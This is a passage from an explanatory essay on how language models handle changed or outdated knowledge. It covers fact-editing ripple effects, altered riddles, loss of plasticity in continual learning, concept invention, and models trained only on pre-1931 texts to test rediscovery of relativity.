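Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told models to assess a passage's reliability but also to base their answer on it. For events before the cutoff, this prompt raised the rate at which o4-mini gave the false answer from 33.9 to 87.0 per cent. The instruction to base the answer on the passage seems to have caused this increase. In a further comparison on later events, that instruction alone made models more credulous, and adding the reliability check reduced this effect. For the earlier events, warning that passages might mislead and telling models to prefer their own knowledge restored 82.5 to 98.9 per cent of the answers that the original prompt had displaced.

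### A new prime minister

Suppose Anna Berg, a Liberal married to Jonas, is the prime minister of a small country, and a language model's answers reflect this. Carl Lind, a Conservative married to Maria, then replaces her. If the model incorporates the change correctly, several of its answers should change and others should not.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister's spouse? | Jonas | Maria |
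| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Liberal | Conservative |
| Who was the previous prime minister? | Berg's predecessor | Anna Berg |
| Who is Anna Berg's husband? | Jonas | Jonas |

To answer the questions about the spouse and the party, the model must combine the new fact with what it already knows about Lind. For the predecessor question, however, it must keep the old fact, because Berg is now the predecessor. If it replaces "Berg" with "Lind" everywhere, it will lose that answer.

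Researchers have tested such consequences mostly by editing a model's weights to change one fact. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes the standard benchmark, which Cohen and others published in 2024. The benchmark checks whether linked facts change along with the edited one and whether unrelated facts stay the same. *ChainEdit* calls logical consequences the hardest part.

*SUIT* (2025) used this benchmark to test three editing methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects. The two better methods always produced the new fact when the question used another name for the same subject. They were right on only 48 to 50 per cent of questions that combine the new fact with another one, like the one about the spouse, and on 21 to 26 per cent of questions about logical consequences. The third method, MEMIT, scored 26 and 19 per cent respectively. All three scored zero on a second type of combined question,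 which may be due more to the questions than to the methods.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that, on average with typical methods, about 62.5 per cent of the linked facts changed as they should have, but 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. At those rates, a model updated with the fact about Lind would probably also give the wrong name for Berg's husband.

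These results show that changing one stored fact doesn't automatically update related facts, but they don't show that models can't reason about a change. An edit changes the weights to produce a new answer and can damage related knowledge. Cohen and others found that stating the new fact in the prompt gave better results than any of the editing methods they tried. When the fact is in the prompt, a model can work out the consequences as it answers instead of relying on a separate memory of each one.

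### Old answers to altered puzzles

A model can still give the old answer when the prompt states a new premise. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles and altered each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

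Nine models answered each question ten times, with a one-sentence explanation and without an extended reasoning mode. A hundred people each answered three original riddles and three altered ones.

| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
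| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8 per cent of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick where there was none. Memory seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. A model that recited a riddle more closely was more likely to solve it but less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in the closeness of recitation multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the original riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. On an altered riddle, this would lower a 50 per cent chance of a right answer to about 43 per cent.

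But memorising the original riddles doesn't make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each recite 43 per cent of them almost perfectly, yet Gemini solved most of the altered versions, while Claude solved about a third.

The comparison favors people, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no remembered answer to mislead them. People make this kind of mistake with familiar material too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. Asking "How is this possible?" about something ordinary also hints at a trick. Most participants resisted the hint, but training on thousands of riddles may make a model more likely to follow it.

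Fascendini and colleagues consider the reply that it is rational to look for a trick, since questions that look like riddles nearly always contain one. They answer that the models still failed to check whether this question needed a trick. That seems right, because the altered premise is in the question itself and checking it takes very little work. A model may be unable to check a startling news report without a search.

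*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) examines whether models fail altered puzzles because they lack the logic or because the familiar wording misleads them. The study altered well-known puzzles to make them trivial, then rewrote some of them with a new setting but the same logic and answer. Models could solve rewritten versions of puzzles that they got wrong in the familiar wording. However, the researchers kept a rewrite only if the model that produced it also answered it correctly. This filter shows that the models were capable of the logic, but it inflates their success rate on the rewrites.

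The same thing happens in arithmetic. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 45 + 36 is 82, because 5 + 6 makes eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Someone who slips back into ordinary arithmetic will say 81. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and others, 2023) found that GPT-4 and other models of the time added much less accurately in unusual bases than in base 10. They still did better than guessing, so they had some general ability to add, but they relied heavily on their familiarity with base 10.

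Kim, Podlasek and others (2025) wrote clinical questions designed to trigger a habitual answer that is wrong for the patient described. Their *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* reports that the models, including OpenAI's o1, did considerably worse than physicians. This comparison with humans is fairer than the one in the riddle study, because physicians have the same habits to overcome.

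None of these studies includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or other models from late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86 per cent suggests that newer models can largely avoid the error with riddles, but models from early 2026 vary so widely that one good result doesn't show how the other newest models would do.

A model that treats a plain question as a trick question usually has a suitable frame but applies another one because of the wording. This is a milder problem than KataGo's with rings, where the concept itself seems to be faulty. It is closer to the problem of the infants in Carey's account who fail at a search task despite having the ability it requires.

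### Stating the date, searching, reasoning and retraining

The simplest remedy is to put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 different years on the small version of OLMo 2. A version fine-tuned with a date in its system prompt gave the right year 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent for one without that training. But the year implied by verb tense matched the prompt only 1.7 per cent of the time. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 2058, the model output 2058 as the current year but used verb tenses that implied it was 2030.

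Larger models did better, though not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B always named the right year, but its verb tenses matched in 53.3 per cent of cases, the highest figure in the study. A wrong tense after "In 2040 there" is a minor error and doesn't prove that the model would miscalculate someone's age, but it does show that these models don't have one variable for the current year that everything else depends on. A full abstraction would let a single correction change both the stated year and the tense.

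Search supplies facts that no prompt could list in advance, and it clearly helped ChatGPT with the news about Maduro. But a model that treats its knowledge as current is unlikely to search on its own. Developers could reduce this risk by running a search automatically whenever a question concerns a person in office or a recent event. The model would still have to accept the results, and Gemini 3 did so only reluctantly.

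Reasoning before answering can help a model detect a changed premise. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models that were nearly perfect on well-known puzzles and did much worse on altered ones. Prompts that asked for structured thinking reliably improved the results, but the models still did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals. Reasoning is less reliable at correcting a wrong date. Gemini 3 produced its theories about simulations and satire while reasoning from the assumption that 2025 was in the future.

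Retraining can change what a prompt doesn't, depending on the kind of training. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations with shifted years, the stated year was within a year of all eight targets. The implied year matched exactly only for 2029, though it was within a year of 2041 and within three of 2017. For 2223, it stayed at 2022. Editing the weights that link years to verb tenses moved the implied year to within six years of every target, but the models still said it was 2022 or 2023.

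The second stage of OLMo 2's pretraining did move the implied year, which suggests that a model needs a large amount of newer text to update both. Such continued training is expensive and can damage older skills. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposes a simpler method, teaching a model during training that people will use it long after its cutoff and that real news will often be surprising. This could make the model more likely to accept true reports without teaching it any new facts. It could also make the model more likely to accept false reports, and Lai and Huang's models already accepted most of those. A test of this method would therefore need to measure the model's response to both true and false reports of startling events.

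## Networks retrained as their task keeps changing

Training a network over many rounds as the world changes is expensive, and it can also make the network worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a network learns French and then German. It has forgotten something if its French gets worse, and it has lost plasticity if it learns German less well than a new network would from the same lessons. Loss of plasticity is the more serious problem for an outdated frame, because replacing the frame requires the network to learn new features.

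### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, built a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network had to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses in one task and stop signs and school buses in the next. The researchers trained the network on 1,200 photographs, going through the set 250 times, then tested it on 200 others and moved on to the next pair. They chose the pairs at random, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

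The network got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to that of a linear network, which only adds up weighted pixels and learns no features, and with some settings it was lower. The 2023 preprint of this work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent.

In a second experiment, an image classifier started with 5 categories and received 5 more at a time until it had 100. It kept training on the old categories too, so forgetting could not explain a decline. Up to 40 categories, it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same photographs. By 100 categories, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the new network's.

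Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. It failed even when the friction stayed the same. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. The training data still changed, because they depend on the robot's own behaviour. In this case the network both forgot how to walk and lost the ability to relearn.

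### Standard training choices

One experiment compared training methods on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. A scrambled 7 is still labeled 7, but features that detected strokes in the previous scramble are useless in the new one.

| Addition to plain gradient descent | What it does | Effect over many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all weights slightly at each step | Smaller decline |
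| Shrink and Perturb | Shrinks weights and adds random noise | Almost no decline |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | Larger decline |
| Online normalisation | Rescales each layer's activations | Better at first, worse later |
| Adam | Adapts the step size for each weight | Severe decline |

Adam is one of the most widely used methods in deep learning, and the last three all help in ordinary training, where the task stays the same. The two that helped here needed careful tuning, and the wrong settings made the decline worse. Weight decay alone kept the network improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks.

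### Why old features persist

Three changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. The first was a growing number of dead units, which output zero for every input. For example, a unit that computes x − 5 and turns negative results into zero is dead if x always lies between 0 and 1. A small change to its weights doesn't change its output, so gradient descent doesn't update them. In the digit experiment, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks at one step size. With Adam, about 60 per cent died.

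The weights also grew. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10 per cent but a weight of 10 by only 0.1 per cent, so the same training step alters a network with large weights much less.

Finally, the activations varied along fewer directions. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the relative strength of direction k, and the strengths add up to 1. If a layer uses four directions equally, its effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97 per cent of the strength and three have 1 per cent each, the rank is about 1.2. A network in that state starts each new task with very few distinct features and has to fit the new data with combinations of those.

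These are correlations, and they don't fully explain the decline. Dropout made the decline worse without changing any of the three measures much. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of -0.51 between the share of dead units and final accuracy, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that gradient descent cannot escape from two such states. The first is a dead unit that stays dead on all the new data. The second is duplication, in which two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights. They produce the same activations and receive the same corrections, so they stay identical whatever the new task is, and the network can use them only as a single unit.

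The proof applies to exact copies, but in a small network, a single training step with noise 1 per cent as large as the gradient was enough for copies to start drifting apart. Copies in vision transformers also drifted apart, but not far. It is therefore unclear how often real networks are trapped rather than learning very slowly.

Joudaki and colleagues also argue that loss of plasticity has a useful cause. Networks often generalise by compressing many features into a few, and this compression produces duplicates. They describe loss of plasticity as an extreme form of rich training (training that changes a network's features). If they are right, forming one good frame can make it harder to form the next. Unlike Dohare and colleagues, they found that normalisation helped to prevent the problem, but they used other forms of it and only 40 tasks, so both findings could be correct.

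A network can also keep fitting new data well but generalise badly from them because it relies on features from its early training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* tests a remedy. Image classifiers trained on 10 or 50 per cent of a dataset before they received the rest, which normally leaves a network less accurate than one that had all the data from the start. When the researchers kept the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again as the new data arrived, the classifiers became as accurate as networks that had all the data from the start. Their features also changed more than they did when the weights could grow. In these experiments, the old features had persisted because the training steps were too small to replace them. In reinforcement learning on video games, the remedy helped in some games but made training unstable in others.

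### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the loss. Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, adds a slow replacement of little-used units. At each training step it does the following:

1. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights as usual.
2. Each unit's usefulness score becomes 0.99 times its old score plus 0.01 times its current contribution. The contribution is the size of the unit's activation times the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and -0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
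3. The algorithm exempts recently reset units, for 100 steps in the ImageNet experiment and 1,000 in the one with 100 categories.
4. Among the other units in each layer, it occasionally picks the one with the lowest score. With 512 units and a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000, this happens about once every 200 steps.
5. The chosen unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero.

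Because of the zeros, the new unit has no effect on the network's output until gradient descent changes them. The zeros also give the unit the lowest possible score, so without the exemption the algorithm would soon reset it again.

With this method, accuracy on the ImageNet tasks didn't decline. On the 5,000th task, the network reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the photographs, while a new network took about 125. Its final accuracy was only slightly higher than a new network's, so the earlier tasks mainly made learning faster. The method also eliminated the loss in the experiment with 100 categories. Together with weight decay, it kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps on the unchanging floor.

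Continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting. It scores units only on current data, so a unit that was essential for an old task can score low and be reset. It also replaces units at a fixed rate, whether the network's predictions are good or bad. This gives gradient descent a steady supply of random features to build new ones from, but the method does not detect when the current features are inadequate.

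### Large language models

Dohare and colleagues could not run such long experiments on large language models, because a single training run cost millions of dollars. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained transformers with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting the embeddings. They trained them on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

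At first, most of the models learned Vietnamese faster as they gained experience with other languages. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. This started after one cycle in the two smallest models and after seven in a model with 83 million weights. The onset roughly followed

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

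Some widely used models are already past the predicted onset. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the formula puts the onset at about 10 trillion for a model of its size. But this prediction is an extrapolation, because Llama 3 8B is about 25 times larger than any model used to fit the formula. The effect was also small enough that differences between languages often hid it, and a model past the onset can still learn a great deal.

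There is some evidence of a similar problem in a real model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens predicted text better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but did 2 to 3 per cent worse on several benchmarks after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. Part of this decline was forgetting, because fine-tuning did more damage to the older skills of models that had trained for longer. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

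Using more weight decay in pretraining seems to help language models adapt to new tasks. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The usual setting is 0.1, but models with higher settings generally did better after fine-tuning. In one group, raising it to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71, yet the model did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Choosing between the two by pretraining loss would have favoured the less adaptable model. Linear probes for a text's topic and sentiment were also more accurate with more weight decay, which suggests that the representations were better organised.

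Updating language models with recent text has worked fairly well so far. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models on 114 successive snapshots of the web. They mixed old text in with the new, a method called replay, and matched the held-out loss of a model retrained from scratch while using 2.6 times less computation. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a similar recipe that raises the learning rate again and adds a little old text. Using this recipe, models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new text while getting almost no worse on the old. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that replay can be a better use of computation than a larger model.

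*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) suggests that earlier research was more pessimistic because its experiments mostly used tasks with no overlap, whereas new web text overlaps heavily with old web text. Completely resetting a language model is a poor remedy for lost plasticity. In experiments with *FIRE* (2026), a method that only partly reinitialises the weights, a full reset did worse than continuing to train a model that had lost plasticity.

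So further training can usually keep a language model's facts current for some time, but none of these studies tests whether it can replace an outdated frame. Most new text describes new events in familiar terms, and a model could miss a new concept in a small field with hardly any effect on its average loss, just as the weather networks missed the strongest cyclones.

### Inventing a predicate after a wrong prediction

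Other systems explicitly add a variable when their predictions fail. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models Through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that represents the world with logical rules instead of a neural network. The rules are made of predicates, which are properties or relations such as "is lava" or "is next to".

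After every move, the agent compares its predicted next state with the actual one. If it predicted a change that didn't happen, it deletes the rules responsible. If it missed a change, it looks for a rule that explains it, using templates supplied by the researchers. One template is

P(X, Y) if Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y)

If Q and R are both "parent", the template defines "grandparent". When a template needs a predicate that the agent doesn't have, the agent invents one and defines it using simpler predicates, repeating this until it reaches predicates it already knows. Before storing the new predicate, it checks whether an existing one has the same definition.

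The test was Lava Crossing, a game where the agent must reach a goal on a 10×10 grid without stepping into lava. The agent invented a predicate that amounts to "moving" and used it in two rules, one for changing position and one for dying when the move leads into lava. This reuse makes the predicate an abstraction, though the reuse was within a single game. After 23 steps the agent had settled on 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented predicates. It reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO first succeeded in episode 129. The same rules worked on a larger grid without further learning.

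The comparison with PPO favors the agent, because the researchers gave it the basic predicates as well as the templates. The game is also fully visible and has no randomness. If observations were unreliable, an agent that deletes a rule after a false prediction would soon delete good rules. Lava is deadly throughout the game, so the experiment shows the agent building and correcting a model, but not replacing an established frame with another.

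Having the predicate "moving" makes the rule about lava short enough to find quickly, even though the agent could write out the predicate's definition every time. The invented predicates change the frame in this sense, but they can't take the agent beyond what its basic predicates and templates allow.

### When a new concept pays for itself

An agent that can invent concepts needs a way to decide which are worth having. One way is to use the principle of minimum description length, under which the best theory is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the theory and the data. For a thousand measured falls, the formula d = 4.9t² plus a list of small corrections is shorter than a list of all the distances.

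Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, applies this principle to concepts. Each experience is a list of numbers, each concept is a direction in the space of such lists, and the error is whatever the existing directions can't express. In the simplest version, the total description length is

L = (sum of squared errors) + λ × (number of concepts)

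where λ is the cost of one concept. Suppose the only concept covers the first number in each list, and the experiences are (3, 4) and (1, 2). The errors are 4 and 2, and their squares add up to 20. A second concept for the second number removes both errors, so it is worth adding if λ is below 20.

The paper proves that a useful new direction can always be chosen from the space of existing errors, and that a direction unrelated to those errors has only downsides. It also predicts that concepts should appear suddenly, when the accumulated errors cross the threshold. The paper includes no experiments and doesn't claim that language models work this way.

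As written, the rule can accept concepts that describe only noise. According to the paper, only structured errors lead to new concepts, but the formula applies a single penalty for each direction and none for recording where each experience lies along it. If random noise adds an average squared error of 0.01 per experience in some direction, the total passes 20 after about 2,000 experiences, which is enough for the rule to accept a concept. Imagined experiences also count toward the total, although they contain no new evidence. In one of the paper's examples, an experience with a squared error of 4 doesn't justify a concept, but two imagined repetitions raise the total to 12, which can be enough to justify one.

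The paper acknowledges that the theory is also limited to straight directions in a space whose dimensions someone has already chosen. A concept that depends on the inverse square of a distance would not fit unless the inverse square were already among the recorded numbers.

Finally, the rule assumes that the learner has already found the best fit its current concepts allow. If it hasn't, a persistent error may have another cause, as with the Moon's perigee, where only the calculation was wrong. A network that has lost plasticity can also keep making errors that its architecture could avoid. A useful check before adding anything is to train a new network of the same design on the same data, as Dohare and colleagues did. If the new network does much better, the old one's errors are not evidence that the design needs another variable.

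## Language models trained only on old texts and the rediscovery of relativity

A learner that adds a concept only when its errors accumulate would have had little reason to replace Newton's law of gravity. In 1911 the law had one well-known failure, a slow drift in Mercury's orbit. Four years later, Albert Einstein completed general relativity, which doesn't treat gravity as a force.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a test of general AI in which developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports the proposal in *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily.

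A more detailed version, the Einstein Test, followed in May. A committee would choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and prepare a dataset of everything known before it. The system would receive the open problems of the time and could ask for experimental results. A team of experts would supply any results that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. To pass, the system would have to produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better. The instructions could not point out clues that look important only in hindsight.

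An ordinary language model can't take either test, because its training data already include relativity. Telling it to forget relativity doesn't work well. A typical prompt, reproduced in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tells the model that its memory ends on a certain date and that it never learned anything later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the question is only indirectly related to it. For example, a model playing a diplomat in 1913 might never mention the First World War but still express more concern about Serbia than a diplomat of the time would have. Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts.

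### What Einstein changed

Most nineteenth-century physicists thought of light as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. If the Earth moves through the ether, light should take slightly different times to travel along the direction of motion and across it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no such difference in 1887. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* notes that many physicists continued to believe in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz, for example, proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected difference.

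In 1905 Einstein instead assumed that the laws of physics and the speed of light, c, are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. If one observer assigns an event the time t and the position x, an observer moving at speed v assigns it the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

A clock passing at 60 per cent of the speed of light therefore advances 8 seconds while ours advance 10. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had already used this formula but regarded t′ as a fictitious time, whereas Einstein took it to be time itself. This is a very pure example of a new framing, because Einstein kept the equation and dropped the concept of a single time for everyone, a change that grading only the equations would not detect.

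General relativity came from a coincidence in Newton's physics. An object has an inertial mass, mᵢ, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass, m_g, on which gravity pulls. Newton's laws give

mᵢa = m_g g

so all objects fall at the same rate only if the two masses are equal. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that they were, to about one part in a billion, but nothing in Newton's theory explained why. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist drops some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall equally fast, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which is the equivalence principle. In the finished theory, matter and energy curve space and time, and a falling object follows the straightest path available:

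Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it.

Einstein had the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907 and published it soon afterwards, so a complete collection of texts from before 1911 would contain both it and special relativity. A model trained on that collection could learn the most celebrated step towards general relativity from the texts, but it would still have to find the geometry and the final equations, which took Einstein until 1915. It would need German texts to learn that step, and the largest collections so far are mainly in English.

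### Machina Mirabilis

The independent researcher Michael Hla used an earlier cutoff for Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion weights trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. That text also predates special relativity and quantum theory. Hla wanted to see whether the model could reach any of these theories from evidence in its prompt. According to Zhang Jiaxin, the prompts described phenomena already observable at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment.

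The most interesting answer about the photoelectric effect described light as breaking up into a great many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's explanation of 1905, in which light delivers its energy in packets of size

E = hf

where f is the frequency of the light and h is Planck's constant. One packet must carry enough energy to free an electron, so faint ultraviolet light can work where bright red light fails. The answer has the packets but not the link to frequency, and the link is what explains the effect.

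The idea of pulses may also have come directly from the training data. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses in the ether. Searching the training data for similar passages could show how much of the model's answer came from them.

The model did not develop these flashes of insight further, and most attempts failed outright. It wrote plausible-sounding physics that imitated its sources but did not connect the phenomena to one another.

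It's easy to read too much into a near-miss like this one. If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of resembling a famous idea by accident, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one in a hundred answers will. A judge who knows quantum theory will also fill in the gaps in a vague answer with knowledge that a judge from 1899 didn't have. It would be fairer to report what share of all the answers are good, and to ask the model what its idea predicts.

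The elevator prompt revealed even more of the answer. A researcher could ask a model what is wrong with physics, ask whether gravity and acceleration are related, or describe a sealed elevator in which everything falls equally fast. Each of these prompts leaves the model less to work out than the one before. "Gravity and acceleration are the same" is a fairly natural reply to the last one, and Einstein's achievement was to think of the elevator and see that it mattered.

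### talkie

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford describe training a larger model, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. They chose that date because earlier works are in the public domain in the United States. The model can't be used for Hassabis's test, because people had been writing about general relativity for fifteen years by 1931. The researchers suggest asking it for later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation, but have not reported results for these.

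They have measured how surprising later history is to the model, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times. The measure is

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / (length in bytes)

If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Average surprise rose after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

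Surprise may rise because the world changed after the model's cutoff, but new words and names could also raise it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, tested several models on year-by-year histories. Surprise rose for the later years even in a model whose training data included the history being tested, so a rising curve alone doesn't prove that a model has a cutoff.

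Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on no text about digital computers could write Python programs. They showed it a few example functions and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a small share of the problems, far fewer than a similar model trained on web text, though the share grew slowly with more training. Every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The model probably used the idea that decoding reverses encoding, which is a good generalisation, but the prompt supplied the programming language, and the idea of an inverse is much older than 1930.

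To find out how much the old texts limit the model's performance, the researchers trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from poor scans. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that training on text from ordinary scanning software was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Equations are harder to scan than prose, so poor scans may reduce efficiency further when a model has to learn physics.

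The team hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. It estimates that over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. But in September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Other recent ones are smaller. The largest Polish model in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on texts up to 1918, has 349 million weights.

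### Later knowledge in old texts

The worst problem for all these models is leakage, which is text from after the cutoff getting into the training data. A library may have the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. Levine and colleagues trained a filter to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but some got through. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his laws, giving the wrong year for two of them. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

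Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured leakage more systematically in *A Language Model from 1913*, which introduces TypewriterLM, a model with a cutoff close to Hassabis's date. They questioned several models on 1,744 historical events from before and after their cutoffs. An answer counted if it gave correct information that was not already in the question. Except for the science scores, the table shows results for the versions of the models trained to follow instructions. The science scores are for the versions without that training, on the harder half of a set of school science questions.

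| Model | Weights | Cutoff | School science | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | 2025 | 51.6% | not tested | not tested |

Leakage appears small, at about 9 of 1,025 later events for talkie, but a model that recalls only 13.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff would also fail to recall most of the leaked ones. Machina Mirabilis may therefore have more leakage than its results suggest. Leakage could become more visible as these models get larger and remember more.

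Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a flaw in library records. The recorded date for a volume of a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so a volume from 1964 can be mistaken for a text from before 1913. This flaw is especially bad for the relativity test because physicists publish in long-running journals. A single article from 1916 could contain the whole answer while hardly changing the leakage rate for historical events.

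Attempts to improve a model can also introduce modern knowledge. Newer scanning systems based on language models make fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. Training a model for conversation can also introduce modern knowledge. To turn talkie into a chatbot, its creators first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, then had the language model Claude grade its answers. A modern grader could reward an answer about physics because it resembles what physicists now believe. Hla's chatbot learned directly from answers written by modern models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". This is the safest of the three methods, though modern models still helped to choose the examples.

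### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that cleaner data wouldn't help, because current language models lack a kind of reasoning that discovering relativity required.

1. Almost no data called for general relativity, so Einstein can't have found it by generalising from data.
2. Einstein can't have deduced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and the problem was to find them.
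3. The discovery therefore needed a third kind of inference, abduction.
4. Language models can generalise and deduce, but they can't perform this kind of abduction.

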